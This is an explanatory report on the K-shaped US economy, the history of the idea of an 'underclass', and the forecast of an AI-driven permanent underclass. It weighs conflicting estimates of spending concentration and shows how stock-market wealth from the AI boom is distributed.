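# AI, wealth and spending: the K-shaped economy and the idea of a permanent underclass

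## What do "K-shaped economy" and "permanent underclass" mean?

A K-shaped economy is one in which the income, wealth or spending of richer households grows while that of poorer households stagnates or falls. The two arms of the letter stand for the two groups. A permanent underclass, as people in the AI industry now use the phrase, is a large group whom automation leaves with little income from work, little capital and no realistic way of gaining either. Both phrases spread in the United States in 2025 and 2026, because the AI boom has pushed up share prices and may eventually reduce the value of many people's work. Statisticians can measure a K-shaped economy today, but the permanent underclass is a forecast. A country could have a pronounced K for decades while individual families kept moving between its arms, so figures that show a K are at best indirect evidence for the forecast.

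### Income, wealth and spending

Imagine a couple, a nurse and a bus driver, who earn $90,000 a year between them and receive another $1,000 in dividends. Their income is $91,000, and they spend $84,000 of it. They own a house worth $350,000, shares worth $80,000 and a car worth $15,000. They owe $220,000 on the mortgage and $5,000 on a credit card. Their wealth, or net worth, is what they own minus what they owe, which is $220,000. Income and spending are amounts per year, while wealth is an amount on a given day.

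If share prices rise by 20 percent, the couple's wealth goes up by $16,000. Their income doesn't change, because statisticians usually don't count gains on unsold shares as income, and their spending may not change either. If they feel richer and spend an extra $480 a year, economists call that increase a wealth effect. The couple's propensity to consume out of wealth is then 3 cents a year for each extra dollar of wealth. Their neighbours, who have the same jobs but rent their home and own no shares, gain nothing. The rise in share prices therefore widens the wealth gap between two households with the same pay, but it creates a gap in spending only if the couple spend more.

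To compare groups, statisticians rank households from lowest to highest and divide them into five equal parts (quintiles) or ten (deciles). An American decile holds roughly 13 million households. A household's position depends on the measure used to rank it. A retired widow with a small pension and a valuable house may be near the bottom by income and near the top by wealth. Jeff Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that the available spending data rank households by income, which could distort the picture for people with large fortunes and modest incomes. Households also enter and leave the top decile every year, so a widening gap between deciles does not show that anyone is trapped in one.

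National income can also be split by what it pays for. The labour share goes to people for their work. The capital share goes to the owners of income-yielding assets such as shares, buildings, machines and computing hardware. About 99 percent of the imaginary couple's income is labour income. A chief executive's salary is also labour income, and a pension fund's dividends are capital income, so a falling labour share is not the same as a growing gap between rich and poor. If every household owned an equal amount of capital, the labour share could fall to zero without any household falling behind another. Actual ownership is far from equal. The wealthiest tenth of Americans own roughly 87 percent of the stock market, according to Federal Reserve data reported by Christopher Rugaber (2025) in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom* for the Associated Press.

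### How the K spread

The letter comes from a debate among economists in the spring of 2020 about whether the economy, hit by the pandemic, would drop and bounce straight back (a V), recover slowly (a U) or stay down (an L). On April 17 an anonymous Twitter user called Ivan the K asked why nobody was talking about a K, in which some things recover and others don't. The columnist Barry Ritholtz reproduced the tweet in Bloomberg's *Sadly, One Letter Perfectly Captures the Recovery* (2020) and could find no use of the phrase from before that April.

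Peter Atwater, an economist who teaches at William & Mary in Virginia, did more than anyone to popularise the term "K-shaped", which he had seen on social media. According to William & Mary's *W&M professor brings K-shaped clarity back to market discussion* (2025), he noticed a split in confidence within weeks of the outbreak, as people who could work from home suddenly felt much better while hospital workers, supermarket clerks and factory workers felt worse and worse. Ritholtz used the same letter for industries and their share prices. By September 2020, a fund of technology shares had gained 31.6 percent and a fund of energy shares had lost 40.3 percent.

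Spending followed a different pattern that summer. The top quarter of households had cut their spending by 17 percent and the bottom quarter by only 4 percent, according to figures from the research group Opportunity Insights reported by the economics blog econlife (2020). Share and house prices were rising at the time, making rich households richer, so these households were on the upper arm of the K for wealth but the lower arm for spending.

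People then used the phrase less, because restaurants and hotels reopened short of staff and raised pay to attract workers. Rugaber cites Minneapolis Fed research showing that wages for the bottom quarter of workers, after inflation, grew by 3.9 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, against 3.1 percent for the top quarter. In 2025 this reversed, and wages grew by 1.5 percent at the bottom and 2.4 percent at the top. By December 2025, executives, Wall Street analysts and Federal Reserve officials were all talking about a K-shaped economy, by which they meant the economy in general rather than the recovery from a particular slump.

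People used "K-shaped economy" to mean different things. Some meant wages, as in the Minneapolis figures. Others meant wealth, which had grown at the top because share prices had risen by nearly 15 percent over the year. Retailers and airlines mostly meant spending. Bank of America found that its higher-income card customers spent 2.7 percent more in October 2025 than a year earlier, while its lower-income customers spent 0.7 percent more. Horwich shows, however, that other measures give conflicting results on whether spending is K-shaped at all. Atwater still meant sentiment, and held that how people feel matters more than the economics.

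These four need not move together. Wealth and spending diverged in 2020, and so did wealth and wages in 2023 and 2024, when share prices rose but low-paid workers got the faster raises. Mixing the measures makes the K hard to test. The caption to Marketplace's *COVID's uneven recovery still haunts the economy* (2025) defines a K-shaped economy by growing wealth at the top and "a sense of struggle and vulnerability" at the bottom, so one arm tracks money and the other a feeling. It is hard to see what data could count against a K defined that way. Several of the figures in circulation, including the 2025 wage figures, show both lines rising, one more slowly than the other, which is a milder divergence than a K suggests.

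The distinction matters for AI because the effect Rugaber describes comes through wealth. Spending on data centres has lifted the shares of a few very large technology companies but has so far created few jobs. If those shares crashed, the wealth gap would narrow, but the crash would not make anyone on the lower arm of the K better off.

### "Underclass" before AI

"Permanent underclass" has a longer and more disputed history. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "underclass" into American debate with *Challenge to Affluence* (1963), using it for people whom economic and technological change had made first unemployed and then, gradually, unemployable. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) explains Myrdal's reasoning in newsletter notes on the book. Machines on farms and in factories reduced demand for unskilled labour and some old crafts, while raising it for people with schooling.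 Large firms also began to hire by credentials, tests and interviews, which further favoured the educated. Educated people could be working overtime while others went without work for years, and an ordinary recovery would not close that gap. Children then inherited the condition through bad schools, slums and poor health.

Myrdal blamed the American underclass on failed policy, not technology alone, and thought better policy could fix it. In Sweden, where the government maintained full employment and helped workers retrain and move, automation raised wages without shutting out a large group of people.

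A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in October 1963 sympathised with the programme but complained that Myrdal had asserted that the economy was lopsided without really demonstrating it. Later events supported the complaint. DeLong writes that the decade after publication was among the strongest in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. He is still unsure whether the underlying worry was mistaken or merely early.

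By the time the word "underclass" became famous, its meaning had shifted from economics towards behaviour. In *What is the underclass-and is it growing?* (1989), Christopher Jencks gives much of the credit for popularising it to the journalist Ken Auletta, whose 1981 *New Yorker* articles used the term for jobless men, long-term welfare mothers, alcoholics, drug dealers and street criminals. Jencks thought it caught on because it was vague. Social scientists had produced nearly a dozen definitions when pressed to say how big the underclass was, and whether it was growing depended on which one they picked.

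In one well-known attempt to measure the underclass, Erol Ricketts and the economist Isabel Sawhill looked for neighbourhoods where joblessness among men, families without a male earner, reliance on public assistance and dropping out of school were all common. Brookings' *The Decline of the Underclass* explains that they focused on places rather than people because children may come to see such behaviour as normal where it is concentrated. They found 880 such census tracts, with about 1 percent of the American population in 1980. Jencks pointed out that even in these tracts more than half of working-age adults had regular jobs.

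The sociologist William Julius Wilson (1987), in *The Truly Disadvantaged*, tried to combine the economic and behavioural meanings of "underclass". Wilson's underclass consisted of inner-city families and individuals "outside the mainstream of the American occupational system": people without skills or steady work, people in street crime, and families in long-term poverty or on long-term welfare. Wilson stressed two causes, shifts in the urban economy and the departure of middle-class and steadily employed Black families from the ghetto. Wilson also reported that most Americans who became poor stayed poor for only a year or two, but that about 60 percent of those who were poor at any given moment were in a spell that would last eight years or more. The two findings are consistent because a count taken on a single day is more likely to include a long spell than a short one.

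Many liberals wanted to drop the word "underclass". Wilson answered that avoiding it would hide a real change in the ghetto and leave conservatives to explain it. Herbert Gans, also a sociologist, was the most persistent objector. In *The War Against the Poor* (1995), Gans distinguished terms, which describe people, from labels, which stigmatise them, and argued that "underclass" had become a label that put the poor outside the class structure. In *Reparations Versus Economic Integration* (1994), Gans had described how the economy drives surplus workers out of the labour force, others then call them an underclass, and the label becomes a reason to deny them help. By then Wilson had switched to "ghetto poor", partly because of Gans's criticism.

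The underclass shrank. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Overestimating the Underclass, Failing to Understand the Poor* reported Sawhill's estimate that the population of underclass areas had more than tripled after 1970. By the 2000 census, Brookings found, fewer poor people lived in such neighbourhoods than in the 1980s. Charles Murray, a conservative critic of welfare, wrote in *The Underclass Revisited* (1999) that hardly anyone discussed the subject any more, but warned that the underlying problems remained. Even so, observers had twice in forty years seen a self-perpetuating class forming at the bottom of American society, and both times the figures moved the other way within a couple of decades.

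### The San Francisco meaning

The word "underclass" came back as a joke among people who build AI. Kyle Chayka, writing in the *New Yorker*, thought the joke expressed a sincere fear, and compared the expected class to Marx and Engels's lumpenproletariat, the outcasts below the working class. The fullest account is Jasmine Sun's essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, first published in the *New York Times* in April 2026. According to the theory she describes, people have a short time left to build wealth before AI and robots replace human labour and everyone stays "frozen in their current class positions". A 23-year-old founder told Sun that this year was the "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect this scenario.

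This revives Myrdal's economic meaning but applies it much more broadly. One American in a hundred lived in Ricketts and Sawhill's underclass tracts, while the new underclass would include most of the population, even software engineers. Retraining, Myrdal's cure, would no longer work either, because it helps only if some other kind of work is still worth paying for.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026), published in May by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Sun using the older meaning of the term. It argues that human wants are unlimited, so workers displaced by machines will find other things to do and no AI underclass will form. It warns instead that a universal basic income or a job guarantee, funded by taxes on AI, would support people who could work but don't, and would bring back the joblessness, crime and family breakdown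 that Sawhill wrote about in 1989. The two essays are therefore about different people. Sun's underclass can't find anyone to pay for its work, while City Journal's turns down available jobs. Whether benefits discourage work is a serious question when there are jobs to refuse, but it matters much less in the economy Sun's sources imagine.

### Four claims

The forecast that Sun reports runs several ideas together. Set apart, they are:

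1. Most work loses its market value. Machines become able to do essentially all economically valuable work at least as cheaply as people, a state called full automation, and employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs.
2. Income goes to the owners of capital. What firms used to pay in wages, they pay to whoever owns the machines, the software and the companies.
3. Ownership stops changing hands. People without capital can no longer save their way into it out of wages, and those who have it keep it and pass it on.
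4. People without capital cannot force a change. They have lost their bargaining power, meaning the ability to get better terms from employers or governments that need their work, taxes, votes or consent.

The claims depend on one another less than the slogan implies. Income can shift towards owners while wages rise, if profits rise faster. If wages collapsed in a country where a public fund owned much of the capital, many people would be out of work without being poor. Large fortunes might also be divided among heirs or lost to bad investments, even if people earned little from work.

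The word "permanent" depends mostly on the last two claims, and the final one is more about politics than economics. A majority that still had votes and could make them count could tax the owners. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said he worries that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have from creating economic value. When Sun asked his co-founder Jack Clark whether AI would produce a permanent underclass, Clark called it "basically a societal choice", which makes sense only if most people would still be able to choose.

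## Is spending concentrating among the richest households?

Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimates that the highest-income tenth of American households did 45.8 percent of consumer spending in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that surveys household budgets, put that group's share at 22.9 percent in 2024. The share could not have doubled in a year, so the two estimates conflict. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) concludes that both are almost certainly wrong, with Moody's probably too high and the government's too low.

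Headlines about the K-shaped economy often confuse rich households' share of spending with how fast their spending is growing compared with everyone else's. Spending is concentrating only if that share is rising, whether it is a fifth or a half. The American evidence suggests that the share is well below half and has either stayed flat for 25 years or risen by a few percentage points. It also suggests that rich households' spending began growing modestly faster than everyone else's in 2023, and that this gap had mostly closed by the summer of 2026, except at the very top.

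### How Moody's gets to nearly half

Moody's estimate of the top tenth's share of consumer spending became famous in early 2025, when Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reported it as 49.7 percent, the highest since at least 1989. The top tenth then meant households making about $250,000 or more. That September, Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) gave 49.2 percent for the second quarter, also the highest since 1989. Both figures can be records only if Moody's revised the first one down in between.

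Moody's estimates each income group's spending indirectly, without observing purchases. Its chief economist, Mark Zandi, estimates how much each group saves, subtracts that from its income and counts the rest as spending. The saving estimate combines two Federal Reserve sources. The Survey of Consumer Finances records every three years what households at each income level own, and the Financial Accounts record every quarter how much money flows into each kind of asset. Alan Greenspan suggested combining them in the late 1990s, when he chaired the Federal Reserve, and two of its economists, Dean Maki and Michael Palumbo, worked out how to do it.

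In its simplest form, the method counts any change in a household's wealth that price changes don't explain as saving, then subtracts saving from income to estimate spending. If a group has an income of 100 and its wealth rises by 85 over the year, with 75 of that from rising share prices, the group saved 10 and spent 90. If share prices account for only 50, it saved 35 and spent 65. An analyst who puts saving at 10 when it is really 35 therefore overstates the group's spending by 38 percent, and can't detect the mistake from the calculation because it uses no records of actual spending. If everyone else together spends 190, the mistake also raises the group's estimated share of all spending from about 25 percent to 32 percent.

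Mistakes like this are most likely in a stock market boom, when price changes are much larger than what anyone saves. The Moody's share rises and falls with asset prices, which Zandi takes to mean that rich households spend some of their gains. That is plausible, but an analyst who attributed too much of the growth in wealth to prices would get the same pattern even if nobody's spending had changed.

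The method also depends on accurate incomes for each group, and Moody's originally used income before tax. Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected on X that the top tenth probably gets about half of all income before tax, but only 30 to 37 percent after taxes and benefits. People with high incomes also save a larger share of their income, so their share of spending should be lower still. Moody's has since allowed for taxes, and its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending fell from 49.2 to 45.8 percent, which is still well above Levy's upper figure of 37 percent.

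Beacon Economics, a consultancy, makes a similar objection to the Moody's estimate that the top *fifth* of households does nearly 60 percent of spending. The Congressional Budget Office, which uses tax records, finds that the top fifth gets roughly half of income after taxes and benefits. If total income were 100 and the overall saving rate were 5 percent, these two figures would mean that the top fifth spends 57 out of an income of 50. Everyone else would spend 38 out of 50, saving 24 percent of their income, which is very hard to believe of ordinary American households.

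Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, and Horwich thinks there is ample evidence that wealth supports spending this way. That could raise the top fifth's spending somewhat, but it doesn't explain why bus drivers and shop assistants would be saving a quarter of their pay.

Zandi has conceded part of this. He told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of 45 percent, but would fight hard for the claim that the share of the top tenth and top fifth has risen significantly over the past 30 to 35 years.

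### Asking people what they bought

The 22.9 percent figure comes from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys. About 20,000 households answer interviewers' questions on their large and regular expenses, and about 11,000 keep a diary of small purchases. The surveys count what people pay out of their own pockets, including rent, but not mortgage principal repayments or the health care that employers and governments pay for. The total also includes personal insurance and pensions, which are mostly contributions to Social Security and retirement plans that few people would call spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), this category makes up 12.4 percent of the total.

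The average household in the top tenth spent $125,893 in 2014 and $179,513 in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. That spending rose 43 percent, but everyone else's rose slightly faster, so the top tenth's share of total spending fell from 23.5 to 22.9 percent.

Surveys may miss the rich, who are the most reluctant to discuss their incomes and spending. In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Hoham and Yang find that the top fifth has about 47 percent of all income in the Consumer Expenditure sample, but 60 percent in the Survey of Consumer Finances, which includes extra high-income households by design. If the Consumer Expenditure sample misses that much of the top fifth's income, it probably misses much of their spending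 too.

People at all income levels also forget some of their spending, especially gambling losses, media subscriptions and alcohol. The spending reported in the surveys now adds up to less than 60 percent of personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the measure of consumer spending that goes into GDP, partly because people forget and partly because the surveys and PCE count different things.

Even so, the missing spending can't explain the Moody's figure. Suppose total spending is 100 and the surveys capture 60. The top fifth does about 38 percent of the captured spending, or about 23. For its share of all spending to reach 60 percent, it would have to do 37 of the missing 40. But much of what the surveys miss is health care paid for by employers and public programmes, as Beacon points out, and that doesn't go mainly to rich households.

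Researchers at the Bureau have tried to repair the surveys by fitting them to the GDP figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which is still a prototype, works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers match each item in the surveys to a category in the GDP figures.
2. They add estimates for spending that the surveys leave out. A household with health insurance through work, for example, gets the average premium that employers in its state pay for that type of plan.
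3. They adjust the spending of the top 5 percent of spenders, because they expect underreporting there.
4. They scale up reported spending in each of 150 categories until it matches the national total.

Scaling up corrects total spending but not each group's share of it. If rich households spend 40 on restaurants and everyone else spends 60, but the rich report only half of their spending while the others report two-thirds, the survey records 20 and 40. Scaling these up to a total of 100 gives 33 and 67, so the rich appear to do a third of the spending instead of two-fifths. The adjustment for the top 5 percent should offset some of this error, but it is hard to know whether it is large enough.

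The March 2025 release of the prototype covers 2000 to 2023. The top tenth's share of spending was 26.3 percent in 2000, 25.0 percent in 2020 and 25.7 percent in 2023. The researchers rank households by spending, adjusted for household size, while Moody's and the Consumer Expenditure Surveys rank them by income, so the figures describe different households even though they often appear together. The top tenth by spending contains the biggest spenders by definition, so its share should be larger than that of the top tenth by income. Hoham and Yang cite related government figures, which combine data on income and spending, in which the top tenth of earners does only about 20 percent of the spending.

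The surveys suggest that the top tenth of households does at least about 20 percent of spending, and Levy's argument about after-tax income suggests that its share is at most somewhere in the thirties. Between a quarter and a third seems the most reasonable guess, though nobody has measured it well. That would be two and a half to three times what the group would spend if every household spent the same.

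### Has the share gone up?

Zandi's stronger claim is that the top fifth's share of spending has grown. Pringle (2026) reports in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* that this share, in the Moody's data, rose from 50 percent in the run-up to the dot-com bubble to 60 percent in early 2026.

Hoham and Yang followed the same basic method and found a much smaller rise. They subtracted each household's taxes before dividing up income, as Moody's later did, and reported averages over several years to smooth out quarterly noise. The top fifth's share of spending rose from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent between 2020 and mid-2025. Its share of earnings rose from 54 to 60 percent over the same period, so its spending did not keep up with its income.

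The top fifth's share of spending in the Consumer Expenditure Surveys has barely moved in 35 years, a result described as suspicious in the Bloomberg column. The surveys have captured a shrinking part of total consumer spending over recent decades. If rich households account for a growing part of the missing spending, their share could look flat in the surveys while it was actually rising.

The most widely quoted evidence against a rise comes from a February note by Samuel Tombs, an economist at the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026). He reported that the top fifth's share of spending had stayed at 40 percent for 25 years. The bottom fifth's share has also held steady, at roughly 9 percent, according to Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026). Both figures are very close to those in the government's prototype, so they may not be independent evidence.

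Tombs also tested whether sales were growing fastest for the things rich households buy most of, as they should if those households were driving the growth in spending. He found no such pattern in 2025. Spending on clothes, of which the top fifth buys about a third, grew by 6 percent, while car sales, of which it buys two-thirds, grew by only 2 percent. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on estimates of saving, but it can't show who bought the extra clothes. If rich customers bought all of them, the growth in clothing sales would wrongly suggest that ordinary shoppers were spending more.

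| Estimate | Top tenth's share | Top fifth's share | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | about 60% (early 2026) | top fifth: 50% before the dot-com crash |
| Hoham and Yang | – | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) | top fifth: 53% (1990s) |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | – | 40% (2025) | top fifth: 40% for 25 years |
| Prototype distribution of PCE (ranked by spending) | 25.7% (2023) | about 40% (2017 to 2021) | top tenth: 26.3% (2000) |
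| Consumer Expenditure Surveys | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2020s average) | top tenth: 23.5% (2014) |
| Government data combining income and spending | about 20% | about 35% | stable since 2004 |

A rise of a few points since the 1990s is quite possible, given what the surveys miss. The ten-point rise in the Moody's data has much less evidence to support it. In either case, most of the concentration was already there in the 1990s, long before investment in AI data centres began. Even on Hoham and Yang's figures, the top fifth accounted for more than half of spending then.

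### The New York Fed's 200,000 shoppers

The best evidence on recent spending growth comes from the New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), which does not estimate any group's share of spending. Rajashri Chakrabarti and three colleagues used purchase data from 200,000 people in a panel run by Numerator, a market research firm. They looked at retail spending excluding cars, because car sales are volatile. They first checked the panel against the Census Bureau's monthly retail figures and found that total spending had grown at a similar rate in both since January 2023.

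They then divided households into those earning less than $40,000 a year, $40,000 to $125,000, and more than $125,000. The high-income group is much broader than the one in the Moody's headlines. In the government's 2025 survey, the top fifth of households began at $160,635, so a $125,000 cut-off includes roughly three in ten households.

Prices have not risen equally for everyone, so the researchers built a separate price index for each income group. They took the price changes for food, clothing, petrol, furniture and other retail goods in each city, and weighted them by the share of its retail budget that each group spends on each category. Suppose food prices rise by 10 percent and furniture prices by 2 percent. A family that spends 60 percent of its retail budget on food and the rest on furniture faces inflation of 6.8 percent, while one that spends 30 percent on food and the rest on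 furniture faces 4.4 percent. If both spend 8 percent more dollars than the year before, the first family buys only about 1 percent more goods and the second more than 3 percent more. The index uses the same rise in food prices for both families, so it would not show if cheap brands went up faster than expensive ones.

After this adjustment, high-income households were spending about 7.6 percent more in March 2026 than in January 2023, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics*. Middle-income households were spending about 3 percent more, and low-income households just over 1 percent more. Most of the gap opened in 2023, soon after many pandemic-era subsidies for low- and middle-income households expired. Low-income households cut their real spending that year and did not return to the January 2023 level until mid-2024. Middle-income spending stalled for most of 2023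 before it started to grow.

Within the high-income group, each bracket's spending grew faster than that of the bracket below it, except among households making $250,000 or more. The researchers think this is because these households spend unusually large amounts on expensive restaurants, entertainment, education and insurance, which Numerator doesn't fully cover. The study therefore probably understates growth at the very top, where Moody's finds most of the divergence. In a companion post, the New York Fed attributes the gap mainly to faster growth in wealth at the top and higher inflation at the bottom.

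The results depend heavily on the starting date. For most of the period from 2018 to early 2022, low-income households' spending grew faster, helped by pandemic relief and then by rapid wage growth in low-paid jobs. The change in 2023 was therefore partly the end of an unusually good period for poorer households. In March 2026, Horwich used an earlier release from the same panel, measuring from 2020 without adjusting for inflation, and found that spending had grown by 29 percent among low-income households and 36 percent among high-income households. Horwich described any K-shaped trend as subtle. Moody's reported growth of 62 percent for the top tenth over roughly the same years.

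The New York Fed and Pantheon can both be right. Suppose high-income households did 40 percent of retail spending in January 2023. If their spending grew by 7.6 percent by March 2026 and everyone else's grew by 2 percent, their share would rise to 41.3 percent. A change that small would be easy to miss in a household survey, and a chart of 25 years of data would look flat. Low-income families, though, saw almost no improvement over those three years.

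### Bessent's C-shaped economy

In June 2026, Zandi wrote that the K-shaped economy "remains firmly intact". He estimated that the top fifth's spending had grown by 4 percent after inflation over the year to the first quarter, while everyone else's had not grown. On August 4, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, "I can say here definitively, the K-shaped economy is over."

Bessent said that the economy was now C-shaped, with lower earners catching up. His main evidence was a 2 percent real wage gain for the bottom quarter of workers. Pringle (2026), in *Scott Bessent just declared the K-shaped economy is over*, thinks he was probably referring to Treasury data showing growth of 1.7 percent for blue-collar workers in the first five months of President Trump's term. If so, the figure was more than a year old and described a different group. Bessent also pointed to the administration's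 tax cuts, including those on tips and overtime, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had suggested that higher petrol prices caused by the Iran war had cancelled out almost all of the promised windfall.

Bank of America's card data gave him better support. The bank divides its customers into thirds by estimated income and tracks what each household spends on credit and debit cards. The data record actual purchases and come out within weeks, but they cover only one bank's customers and presumably leave out most rent and many very large purchases. They also show only how fast each group's spending is growing, not its share of the total.

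The gap had been wide the previous winter. The January edition of the Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026) reported that card spending was up 2.4 percent on the year among higher-income households but only 0.4 percent among lower-income households. By late July, Aditya Bhave, the bank's chief US economist, was writing that spending excluding petrol had stopped being K-shaped, at least for the past two weeks. A week after Bessent's interview, the August *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026) called the narrowing "the great convergence" and dated it from May. In July, spending was up 5.4 percent among lower-income households and 4.9 percent among middle-income households.

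Timing also explains some of the disagreement with Zandi. His figures and the New York Fed's stopped in March, before the card data began to converge in May.

Bhave acknowledged that part of the convergence comes from an unusually weak base for comparison. The gap had opened in mid-2025, when lower-income customers were cutting back, and the bank was measuring their summer 2026 spending against that period. For example, a poorer household's monthly card spending might fall from $1,000 to $990 in the first year and then rise 5.4 percent to $1,043 in the second, while a richer household's rises from $1,000 to $1,030 and then 5 percent to $1,082. The poorer household's spending grew faster in the second year but less over the two years combined.

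The evidence on wages is less clear. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's June figures showed hourly pay growing by 3.6 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 3.9 percent for the highest-paid. Pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter had not been ahead at any point in 2026. Bank of America, however, found that after-tax pay in lower-income households had grown by 5.2 percent in July, faster than in higher-income households for the first time since December 2024. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The Atlanta Fed averages over twelve months, so a change that began in May would hardly show up by June, while Bank of America averages over three months. After-tax pay can also rise without a raise if employers withhold less tax.

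The convergence did not extend to the top 5 percent of earners. Their card spending kept growing faster than everyone else's even as their wage growth slowed, which the bank attributes to rising share prices. If the bank is right, the upper arm of the K had narrowed by August to about one household in twenty. The New York Fed's panel is weakest on these households, and they are the hardest to recruit for the Consumer Expenditure Surveys.

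Economists interviewed for NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?* (September 2026) doubted that a single letter could describe these trends. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees wages converging between workers with and without college degrees, but he complains that people now use "K-shaped" for any increase in inequality. Claudia Sahm, an economist at New Century Advisors, said that "everybody's bringing their own data" and that none of it is very good.

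The newest government figures, published on October 29, 2026, show that the top fifth did 38.9 percent of spending in 2025. Compared with the previous year's release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025), average spending grew by about 8 percent in the lowest fifth, 6 percent in the top fifth and 3 percent in the three groups between them. This pattern fits neither letter, but it resembles one that Barclays had already found in incomes and called a U. Between 2019 and 2024, real incomes grew by 14 percent in the bottom fifth and 15 percent among the very richest, with smaller gains for upper-middle-income households.

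An 8 percent rise at the bottom is hard to reconcile with Bank of America's data, in which lower-income customers' spending was shrinking or flat for the second half of that year. Some of the difference may be noise, since the government shutdown kept interviewers from collecting any data in October and November 2025, and the Bureau changed which areas it sampled that year. On the usual schedule, the Bureau will not publish survey results for 2026, the year Bessent was talking about, until late 2027.

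## Who owns the wealth created by the AI boom?

Most of the wealth created by the AI boom belongs to people who were already rich. When share prices rise, about half of American households' gains go to the wealthiest 1 percent, and one or two percent go to the less wealthy half. The boom has also made a few thousand employees of private AI companies very rich very quickly. They attract more attention than other shareholders but own a tiny part of the total.

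### The Federal Reserve's estimates

The best figures come from the Distributional Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of how much wealth each group of American households has. They rank households by wealth, not income.

In the second quarter of 2026, the latest period with estimates, the top 1 percent held 32.5 percent of household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3 percent, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). Stock ownership is much more concentrated than wealth overall. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the top 1 percent held 51 percent of stocks and mutual funds and the bottom half less than 1 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's share at 1.1 percent one quarter earlier,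 so about 1 percent is a fair estimate.

These figures are estimates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, its economists combine the two sources that Moody's also uses, quarterly national totals and a survey of households every three years. They calculate each group's share of each asset from the survey, project those shares forward and apply them to the new national total. If they project that a group owns 51 percent of all stocks, and the national total is $60 trillion, they credit the group with $30.6 trillion. As of June 2026, the most recent survey in the accounts was from 2022, according to announcements on the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page. The 2026 figures therefore combine current prices with a forecast of who owns what, and could miss a change in ownership since 2022, such as a wave of small investors buying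 technology stocks.

The bottom half's share of wealth was lower in 2011 than it is now. It rose from 3.5 percent in 1989 to 4.1 percent in 1992, then fell to 0.4 percent by 2011, according to a chart of Fed data on Voronoi, a data visualisation site. The fall was due to housing. A family with a $200,000 house and a $170,000 mortgage has $30,000 of wealth in the house, which a 15 percent fall in its price wipes out. The bottom half has since recovered a good part of the loss, though its share is now below the 2.7 percent it held in 2022.

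### Where ten dollars goes

The table uses the ownership figures to show who gains when share prices rise. It divides a $10 rise in the value of the shares and mutual funds that American households own, assuming that everyone's shares rise by the same percentage. The last column scales the rise to $10 trillion, slightly less than the actual increase in the second quarter of 2026. The top tenth's 87 percent share of the stock market determines the split between the middle groups.

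| Group, by wealth | Households | Share of all wealth | Part of a $10 rise | Gain per household if shares rise by $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 137,000 | 15% | $2.50 | $18 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | 1.2 million | 17.5% | $2.60 | $2.1 million |
| Next 9% | 12.3 million | 36.4% | $3.60 | $290,000 |
| Next 40% | 54.7 million | 28.8% | $1.20 | $22,000 |
| Bottom half | 68.4 million | 2.3% | $0.10 | $1,500 |

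Averages obscure large differences among households, especially in the bottom half. In 2022, 58 percent of American families owned some stock, counting retirement accounts, and 21 percent owned individual shares directly, according to The Motley Fool, an investment website. Many of the 68 million households in the bottom half therefore gain nothing from rising share prices.

The table also leaves out shares held in defined-contribution retirement plans, such as the 401(k), in which a worker's pension depends on how the investments do. The Fed counts those balances separately, and they are spread more evenly. The bottom half holds 5.2 percent of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), while the top 1 percent holds about 12 percent. The plans contain roughly $16 trillion, not all of it in shares. If $2 of the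 $10 rise reaches households this way, which is close to the maximum, the bottom half gets about 10 cents through retirement plans and 8 cents from its other shares, or 18 cents in total. The top 1 percent's part falls from $5.10 to about $4.30. Retirement saving almost doubles what the bottom half gets, but the total is still less than 2 percent of the rise.

Traditional pensions spread even less of the gain. A retired teacher whose pension depends on salary and years of service gets the same cheque however the pension fund's shares perform. If the shares rise, the employer benefits most because it has to put less money into the fund. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the total that such plans owed American households stayed at $16.7 trillion while share prices rose at a record pace.

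### The top 0.1 percent

The wealth gap between the richest households and other rich households has also widened. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calculates from Fed data that the average household in the top 0.1 percent is worth about $204 million. That is 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1 percent, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019 and the highest ratio since 1989. The previous record of 6.5 times was set in early 1998, during an earlier technology boom.

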